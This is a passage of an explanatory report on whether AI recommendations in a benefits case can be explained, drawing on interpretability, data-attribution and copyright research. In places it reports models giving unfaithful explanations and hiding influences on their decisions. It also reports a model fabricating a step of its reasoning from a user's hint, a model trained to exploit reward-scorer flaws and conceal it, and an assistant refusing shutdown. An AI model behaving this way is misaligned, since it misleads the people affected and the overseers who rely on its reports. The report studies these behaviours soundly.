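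Mayne and colleagues also found that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five of their predictors. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on and explained that it would not take active measures. Anyone who believed that explanation would have expected it to do the same when the researchers swapped the sexes, but it swerved into the men.

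In the income-prediction task, the misleading explanations had more to do with education and occupation than with sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to put complicated judgments into words and are not trying to hide a bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but the applicant receives a misleading explanation either way. If the same rate held at the housing office, between 50 and 150 of every 1,000 explanations could mislead applicants about what would happen if they changed their applications.

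### Loan refusals and what they left out

The closest evidence to Marta's situation comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loan applications, job candidates and university admissions, and looked for factors that affected the decisions but did not appear in the models' reasoning. A language model read some of the applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions, and a program then produced pairs of applications that differed in one of those factors. A factor counted as unmentioned if it appeared in the reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of cases where the decision flipped.

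Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model refused one applicant, citing the ratio of debts to income, and approved the other with the same ratio, on the ground that creditworthiness outweighed it. Either explanation would look reasonable in a letter to the applicant, and only comparing them reveals that something else influenced the decisions.

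Two of the models also favoured loan applications with a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. This gives some support to the worry that a model may respond to the tone of a landlord's letter. The models generally favoured women and minorities, but a housing office can't assume that the same would hold for its own model and files. The loan applications were synthetic, and rewriting an application to change one factor sometimes changes others, so the researchers had to discard 42 per cent of the candidate factors.

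Mentioning an applicant's background can also mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, but in the loan task it typically added that the background was irrelevant. An official who found such a remark in Marta's file would not know whether her background had counted against her.

### Training a model to report on itself

If models don't describe themselves accurately by default, developers could train them to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on MMLU questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They recorded when the hint changed the answer and what the answer was without it, then trained a copy of the model to predict both.

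Before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had arranged for the hint to make a difference in roughly half. It got the whole prediction right 8.9 per cent of the time before training and 83.4 per cent afterwards. A different model of the same size, trained on the same records, reached 58.1 per cent.

Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about its own workings that is harder for others to access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for results of this kind. On this account, a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must first learn to translate them, so the first model's advantage comes from the architecture and does not show introspection. Other results give less support to privileged access.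 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions an experiment in which models predicted their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted the temperature of other models.

The housing office doesn't need to settle this, because it can use an accurate report whatever the reason for its accuracy. But reports that are wrong about one time in six on short exam questions are not accurate enough to settle a dispute about a benefit. The training also needs examples with known answers, which come from removing something from the input and running the model again. The office or its supplier would therefore have to run many of these tests on benefits files before it could train a model to predict their results. Li and colleagues want people to validate such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

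### What can go into Marta's letter

Suppose the model cites the household's income, the limit and the brother's wages. An official can check these points against the file and the rules. If she does, and agrees that they justify a refusal, they become the authority's reasons and can go into the letter. The model's explanation has then served as a draft, and it no longer matters much whether it accurately described how the model reached its answer.

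The official may also be wrong about what swayed her. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes 1977 experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. The letter is still useful, because Marta can dispute the grounds it gives whether or not they swayed the official.

A sentence such as "the system recommended refusal because of your income" describes the process, so it needs support beyond the model's own account, which can be wrong even about how the model added two numbers. That account isn't enough where EU law gives Marta a right to know the procedure "actually applied" to her data. The office could write the sentence after a counterfactual test like the one that lowered her income to 2,050 euros, and could include the result in the letter.

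The official can still use the model's explanation to find things to test. If much of the written reasoning is about the landlord's noise complaints, she should remove them from a copy of the file and see whether the recommendation changes. She should work from the full reasoning if the supplier provides it, and the office should keep that text with the file.

The office can conclude very little from what an explanation leaves out. If the explanation mentions only Marta's payslips, the office still can't assure her that her surname played no part. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations gave only financial reasons in the pair of loan decisions that differed by a sentence about religion. If Marta asks whether her surname mattered, the office will have to change it and run the model again, probably a thousand times or more.

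## Tracing an answer inside the model

A researcher who has a model's weights can look for the cause of an answer in the model's calculations, without relying on its own account. In the best-known attempt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. If their method worked on Marta's file, it could show whether her surname had pushed the model towards refusal. It might also reveal influences that nobody at the housing office had thought to test.

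### A readable substitute

A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. Researchers would like to know what each neuron represents, but a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things.

In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network to imitate the neuron blocks. It consists of *features*, which work like neurons, except that training keeps almost all of them at zero for any given token. In simplified form, the training minimises

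loss = reconstruction error + λ × activity penalty

The reconstruction error measures how far the substitute's outputs differ from those of the original blocks. The penalty grows as more features are active, and λ sets the balance between the error and the penalty. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas, so researchers can label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

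To explain one output token, the researchers record which features are active and calculate how much each of them contributes to later ones:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activity of feature s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to feature t. Feature t becomes active if the effects it receives add up to more than its threshold. Suppose a feature for "first number ends in 6" contributes 1.0, a feature for "second number ends in 9" contributes 1.2, and the threshold is 1.5. Then t responds only when both are active, and the researchers would label it "6 plus 9".

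The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts. The default setting cuts the number of features about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group related features by hand into a few labelled boxes.

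All of this describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by changing the activity of features in Haiku. Haiku answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas, although the prompt does not mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

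### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can try every pair of two-digit numbers and see exactly when a feature responds. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One added rough sizes, something near 36 and something near 60, to get about 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for "6 plus 9" worked like an entry in a memorised table and activated features for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

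Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The test confirms that the two paths are largely separate, but it doesn't confirm every detail.

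When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for the same conversation showed no sign of this schoolbook method. Haiku learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but its way of adding developed during training because it gave good predictions, and nothing in that process required the description to match the method.

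The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises, in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to a journal whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. Haiku apparently worked out the year by adding the volume number to a date near the journal's founding. A model might similarly total Marta's payslips by rough size and last digit while its explanation describes ordinary addition. The unfaithful explanation does no harm here because an official can check the total with a calculator, but most of what a model does with a benefits file cannot be checked so simply.

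### A diagnosis and a borrowed answer

In the example closest to casework, Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain below her right ribs, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver values, and asked what other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the patient's details activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named, and these activated features for its other symptoms. Her pregnancy contributed most, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about reduced appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

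A similar graph for Marta would be valuable because it would rank the parts of her file by how much they influenced the recommendation. But the researchers had chosen a textbook case, and they warned that this evidence doesn't justify trusting medical answers without an expert. In a less typical case, a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku was really weighing two diagnoses against each other.

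They also traced a planted hint of the kind used to test written reasoning. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4. Haiku's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the hint. An official would want to know whether a model had done the same with the landlord's opinion in Marta's file. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and the graph did not show why Haiku had used the hint.

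### How much the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

The substitute often fails to match the original model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best substitute picked the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text. They give no such figure for Haiku, but its substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the small model's. When they study a single prompt, they add the missing amounts back as "error nodes" so that the output matches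 exactly. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and in one request for malicious software, these nodes made up nearly all of the graph for the disguised words.

The method also takes as given how attention moves information. When the researchers asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows a "B", but did not show how Haiku selected 1945 as the correct year. In Marta's case, the graph might show that the figure of 2,310 euros reached the point where the model wrote its recommendation, but not why the model used that figure and not another.

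The graph also omits features that stayed inactive. If something in the file suppressed a feature for "applicant qualifies", the suppression could be the whole reason for the refusal, but it would not appear in the graph unless a researcher thought to look for it.

Tracing is also laborious. A trained person can usually understand a graph within one to two hours, and testing it takes longer. Each graph explains only one token, so if the model's two paragraphs about Marta contain 200 tokens, a full trace would take 200 to 400 hours before any testing. The office would have to pick one decisive token, which is difficult. In "household income is above the limit", the word "limit" follows almost automatically from the words before it, so its graph would mostly explain the wording rather than the decision. The better choice is the first token at which the model could still have reached either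 decision. If the model reasoned in writing beforehand, that token may depend mainly on the reasoning, which would then need tracing as well.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if the office found the time and obtained a clear graph that survived its tests, another team might find a different explanation that fits equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could check a vast number of possible explanations.

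One network had learned the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can calculate this in several ways, with different intermediate steps but identical results. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

The researchers looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could perform its task on their own. They found 85 that worked perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in an average of about 536 ways, giving some 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. When the researchers widened the network's inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but no network in the experiments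 on network size had just one explanation.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the problem may be smaller in a larger network. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who believes it should show why. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. This is true for many purposes. If two explanations make the same predictions about every change to Marta's file, she loses nothing by receiving only one.

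*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations can fit the tested inputs equally well yet disagree about new ones. The paper takes its name from an experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a brain scan of a dead fish. Several methods for interpreting models likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends running the same analysis on such a network as a control. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them.

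It also answers two other replies. One is that a network really carries out one particular calculation, whatever researchers can prove about it. That may be true, but researchers still need evidence that identifies that calculation. The other is that researchers should prefer the simplest explanation, but in the XOR experiments many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers had selected for simplicity.

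Redundancy inside the model causes much of the difficulty in tracing an answer. If Marta's income and the landlord's letter were each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone would change nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. The office's tests of one fact at a time have the same weakness.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested what this could mean for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, which must include the system's general logic. He used GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, and a task like completing "Anna and Paul went to the shop, and Paul gave the money to" with "Anna". He searched for the circuit responsible under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and turned each circuit into a standard statement for the documentation. In 73 per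 cent of pairs, the two statements differed. The most common statement (41 per cent of the total) located the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28 per cent) located it in the late layers.

Mahale tested whether the circuits do the same thing despite looking different. He compared which examples each circuit got right and found that they agreed hardly more often than chance would produce. Part of the disagreement came from the circuits' size. When he compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27 per cent of pairs still differed, against 38 per cent for random circuits. The search therefore finds something real, but too little to rely on in an official file. His study covers one small model and one task, and tests a method for finding the parts behind a task across many prompts. Attribution graphs explain single prompts, so his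 percentages don't carry over to them directly.

### Automated graphs and lower ambitions

In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had not found a good enough way to group features automatically, but methods have improved quickly since. In November 2025, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to summarise what each group of features responds to and what the group does, on open models with 8 and 32 billion weights. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu gave a language model the feature descriptions and had it form the groups. By their automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On questions like the one about Dallas, their method found the intermediate state in 97 of 100 prompts. It also labelled 1,000 graphs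 for completions of Wikipedia text, and another model picked out those worth a person's attention.

Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to FLUX.1, an image generator. The graphs for that model still had a median of 310 to 493 nodes after pruning.

Automation could reduce the hours per graph to minutes, which would remove one of the main practical objections, but the graphs would still leave out the same parts. The 97 prompts are also an easy case because their intermediate steps are known in advance. A question about the capital of Dallas's state, for example, involves identifying the state first. No one knows in advance what intermediate steps to expect in Marta's assessment.

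Some leading researchers have lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would measure its progress on concrete safety problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team member Neel Nanda pointed out that a simple technique had worked better than complex ones in Anthropic's work on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Others still pursue that goal, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists among six current directions of research. The survey also finds that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what models can do, and warns that partial explanations can create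 false confidence.

### Who could use a trace of Marta's refusal

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on what a person already understands and what she wants to do with it. Marta wants to contest a refusal, so she would need a summary in a sentence or two. A graph with hundreds of features would help her no more than the complex formula that the EU's highest court rejected as unintelligible. The court also wanted an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A graph has an advantage over the model's own account here, because researchers can test it inside the model. But the graph would cover only part of that procedure, and for most files it might not produce a usable account.

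Her question about the surname is especially hard to answer. In the invented test, changing it shifted the refusal rate by only seven points, and an effect that small could easily disappear when the program prunes the graph. If features for her surname did appear and passed a test in the model, she would have strong evidence for a complaint, but their absence would prove very little. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits, where they see a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters.

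The caseworker has perhaps half an hour for the file and no access to the model's weights, which belong to the supplier. If the supplier provided an automatically generated graph with each draft, she could use it, like the model's written reasoning, to find things to test. A graph that showed nothing wrong might do harm by giving a busy official another reason to sign without reading the file.

An auditor can spend weeks on one system and may obtain access that the office lacks. Tracing is also most useful to her, because she is looking for problems that the supplier doesn't know about or hasn't disclosed. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations. The training had also led the model to follow a requested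 poem with an extra verse about writing it. Suppressing the flaw-related features cut the probability of that verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues knew about the training beforehand, whereas a real auditor would not.

An auditor's finding must also hold up when a colleague repeats the work. Mahale proposes that an explanation should go into an official file only if nearly all defensible settings lead to the same statement. His loosest threshold was 80 per cent of settings, but his best-supported statement reached only 41 per cent. An auditor can avoid this problem by using graphs only to decide what to test. If the graphs for a sample of files suggest that angry letters from landlords make the model more likely to refuse, she can have 500 such letters rewritten in a neutral tone and run a counterfactual test on them. A second auditor could repeat that test without the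 graphs.

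## Tracing an answer to its training data

An attribution graph doesn't show which training texts gave the model its features, and both legal requirements can depend on knowing this. If Marta believes the eviction story made the model's recommendation less favorable to her, a full explanation would have to cover whether it did. To erase the story, a company would first have to find every copy.

### Searching for the model's own words

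The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training data of its OLMo language models. This allowed Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) to build *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and everything the model was trained on. The version with 32 billion weights was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of this for every answer would take too long, so the researchers prepare an index. They treat each position in the training text as the start of an entry and sort the entries like words in a dictionary. A program can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes a little over 40 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

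The tool works in five steps:

1. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest stretch of words that occurs somewhere in the training data. It drops stretches that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure how unusual a stretch is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens, so long stretches with rare words come first.
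3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer, using a standard keyword-search formula called BM25.

The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer in a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displayed web pages with the same words. A user can open these pages and judge whether they are reliable.

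Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The search runs after the model has answered and does not examine its weights. "Household income is above the limit" may appear in thousands of documents, and the model would probably have written it even if any one of them had been missing from the training data.

A text can also influence an answer without sharing a long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool did far worse than a rival method. If a model paraphrased Marta's story, the search could miss the source in the same way.

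The index is more useful for erasure, because it makes a search for Marta's name fast even in trillions of tokens. The search would still miss a document that calls her only "a mother of two from Mill Road", and it would not establish whether the model can still reproduce the story. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool also makes personal information in the training data easier to expose.

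### Estimating the effect of one text

If the story affected the recommendation, the recommendation would have been different without it, or at least less likely. The direct test is to train the model again without the story. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning with this formula:

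I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, such as the eviction story, and q is the output in question. As before, L is the error and θ the weights. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the error on the story would change if each weight changed slightly, and ∇L(q, θ) does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for how much changing each weight would raise the error on the other examples.

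The result, I, is the rate at which the error on q changes as z gets more weight in training. Removing z from the n training examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in error is −I/n.

A simple model has a single weight θ, which is the monthly income it predicts for every household, in thousands of euros. It is trained on two households, with incomes of 2 and 4. The error on each household is L = ½(θ − income)², so training settles on the average, θ = 3. How much does the household with income 4 affect the error on a new household with income 5?

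The gradient is 3 − 4 = −1 for the training household and 3 − 5 = −2 for the new one. H is 1, because this error curve bends equally everywhere. The influence is therefore −(−2) × 1 × (−1) = −2, so removing the training household should raise the error on the new one by an estimated 2/2 = 1.

Retraining on the other household alone gives θ = 2, and the error rises from 2 to 4.5. The estimated change was in the right direction but less than half as large as the actual one. The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weighting, but removing one household here removes half the training data. With 1,000 households, the estimated shift in θ would be within about 0.1 per cent of the true one.

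Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. But the derivation assumes that training has reached a single point where the error is lowest. A neural network can have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

### From digits to language models

H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, that makes about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so no computer can store H, let alone invert it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled the method to models of this size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables.

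One test looked for training texts that had influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top results shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is usually spread over many texts. A complete list of the sources behind Marta's refusal might therefore be very long, with each text contributing only a little. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

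They also concede that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. The method instead approximates how the model would change if it adjusted to one example while staying close to its present weights and outputs. This is useful for studying how models generalise, but it doesn't quite answer Marta's question.

### How well the estimates match retraining

To check an attribution method, researchers remove a random 1 per cent of the training examples, use the method to predict how the error on an output will change, and retrain the model to measure the actual error. They repeat this with different random subsets and compare the order of the predicted errors with the order of the actual ones. The score is 1 if the orders agree perfectly and around 0 if the method is no better than chance.

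Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by training it further on a limited set of examples. Their method, *MAGIC*, scored 0.97 on this model, while two older methods, one of them EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run and calculates the influence of the training data exactly, with all the random choices in training held fixed. For each output, this takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself.

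Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share the computation among 500 outputs. On a fine-tuned model with 92 million weights, the exact method scored 0.995 but needed 500 backward passes through training. Their shared version scored about 0.55 with 100 passes and about 0.39 with 50.

Marta's story would have entered the model in its original training, where the results are much worse. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch and applied MAGIC to the whole run. The numbers grew so large that 44.7 per cent of the scores were unusable. After the researchers capped them, the method scored only 0.17 to 0.22. It scored 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps, but the full run had more than 30,000.

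Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual texts in one training run barely predicted their ranking in another run on the same data. Broad categories of text, such as worked arithmetic examples, kept their influence from run to run. An investigator who trained a replica of the supplier's model could therefore learn something about the effect of local news in general, but very little about the effect of one eviction story.

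*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a more encouraging theoretical result, a method for predicting how a model would have behaved if trained without any chosen part of its data, with a proven limit on the error. Halving that limit requires storing roughly four times as much data. The proof assumes that training is "stable" in a technical sense, an assumption Gunn has checked only in minimal experiments with a tiny model. Checking such methods by retraining takes a lot of computation even for small models, about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

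### Finding the text that taught a fact

A company that has to erase something may care less about exact scores than about finding the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods find them by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents they supplied. A popular method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 per cent when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

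This matters for news, because many newspapers may carry the same story. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, although the distinctive invented names helped it. Yu and colleagues traced the problem to the way the methods average over the whole document, which dilutes the evidence for a fact because that evidence sits in a few tokens. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens, and changing the error measure so that confidently predicted tokens still count, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

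*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used real facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. It compared models trained with and without the relevant sentences to confirm where each fact came from. On average, at most 35 per cent of the ten sentences that the methods ranked as most influential mentioned both parts of the fact. Many of the others mentioned only one part, which may have helped the model indirectly. The researchers warn that errors in these rankings could lead people to blame or remove the wrong data. To find Marta's story, searching for her name is still the better first step.

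### When the documents are in the prompt

Marta's form, payslips and landlord's letter were in the prompt, and so perhaps were the benefit rules, if the office's software fetched them from a database. The office can study the effect of these documents without any training data. Researchers call this context attribution. The basic test removes one document and measures how much less likely the same answer becomes:

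drop = log p(answer | all documents) − log p(answer | all documents but one)

Suppose the probability of a refusal is 80 per cent with the full file, 70 per cent without the payslips and 20 per cent without the landlord's letter. The natural logarithm of the probability drops by about 0.13 without the payslips and 1.39 without the letter, so the office should examine the letter closely. The payslips might still matter, because the form also states the income and removing the payslips leaves that information in the file.

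The ContextCite method removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results. According to *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), it needs full access to the model's output probabilities, which a supplier may not provide. If the supplier doesn't, the office can count refusals instead, as in the counterfactual test.

Many systems also add citations to their answers. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) recounts that in 2023, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences that AI search engines produced. Even when a cited passage supports a sentence, the model may not have used it, since a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

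To detect this, Abbas and colleagues replaced a fact in the supplied passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the same question again. A model that still gave the original date had relied on memory instead of the passages. Across six models with up to about 15 billion weights, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims came from memory. The four largest models still gave citations for 89 to 100 per cent of these claims. An automatic checker that compared claims with passages was no better than chance at identifying the ones that came from memory.

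The rates depend on the test. One model answered from memory in 4.6 per cent of cases when the false date was off by two to five years, and in 16.3 per cent when it was off by more than a century. The largest Qwen model detected the change and disputed the source in about a quarter of its cases.

The housing office could run the same test on the benefit limit, since the model may be using last year's figure from its training data while citing this year's rules. If the office raises the limit in the rules from 2,100 to 2,500 euros and the model's answer is still that Marta's 2,310 euros is too high, the model probably isn't using the rules it cites.

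### Who can run these methods

OLMo is an exception, because most developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and lists training data among the subjects on which they are most opaque. The average may have fallen partly because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* added companies and made several indicators stricter. Scores also vary widely, with the best companies at around 75 points and the middle group at around 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

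Without the training data, neither Marta nor the city can search for the eviction story or estimate its influence. If the supplier licenses the model from another developer, it may not be able to either. A developer that holds the full training data could run a search tool like OLMoTrace, whose core software is freely available. The city could require such searches in its contract, but it would have to trust that the developer had searched everything. It could also choose an open model such as OLMo and search the training data itself.

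The city has a better chance with its own data. If it had a model fine-tuned on 5,000 past benefit decisions, it would know exactly what was in that dataset, and MAGIC works best for fine-tuning. With access to the weights and the training setup, the city could estimate whether a batch of questionable old refusals had made Marta's refusal more likely.

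## Whether the data is still in the model

Even if the company finds the eviction story in its training data, the model may have retained nothing from it that anyone could recover. Copyright lawyers argue over the same point, because a model that retains a protected text may itself count as a copy of it. Two European courts ruled on this one week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

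### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued two companies of the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken" among them. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. GEMA argued that the models had memorised them, since ChatGPT reproduced large parts word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts and that the weights only reflect what the models learned from the training data as a whole.

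The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that the memorised lyrics in the model are a reproduction under copyright law, and that the lyrics in the chatbot's answers are another (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The judges compared the songs with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It did not matter to them that the lyrics exist in the weights only as numbers that make certain words probable. The EU's 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", which is broad enough to allow that reading.

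OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns. The court accepted this for assembling the training dataset but not for training the model. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the court reasoned that a model that permanently memorises lyrics goes beyond the passing analysis that the exception allows. The court also held OpenAI responsible, rather than the users who typed the questions, because the company had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the questions were simple.

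According to Taylor Wessing (2025), GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information. The court rejected a further claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the order forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. The case is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, so the ruling is not final.

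In July 2026 the Regional Court repeated its view when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. These formats discard some detail, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy of it.

### The picture agency's case in London

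Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, its image-generating model. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not link the training to the United Kingdom, and its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

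The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. Popple and Acton (2026), two lawyers who have followed the appeal, explain that this applies to anyone who imports or distributes an "article" that is an "infringing copy", if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Getty said the article was the model.

On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, though she accepted that an article can be intangible and that a model could in principle qualify as one. She agreed that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights during training, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). She rejected as "entirely misconceived" Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed because its making coincided with the making of copies.

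She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

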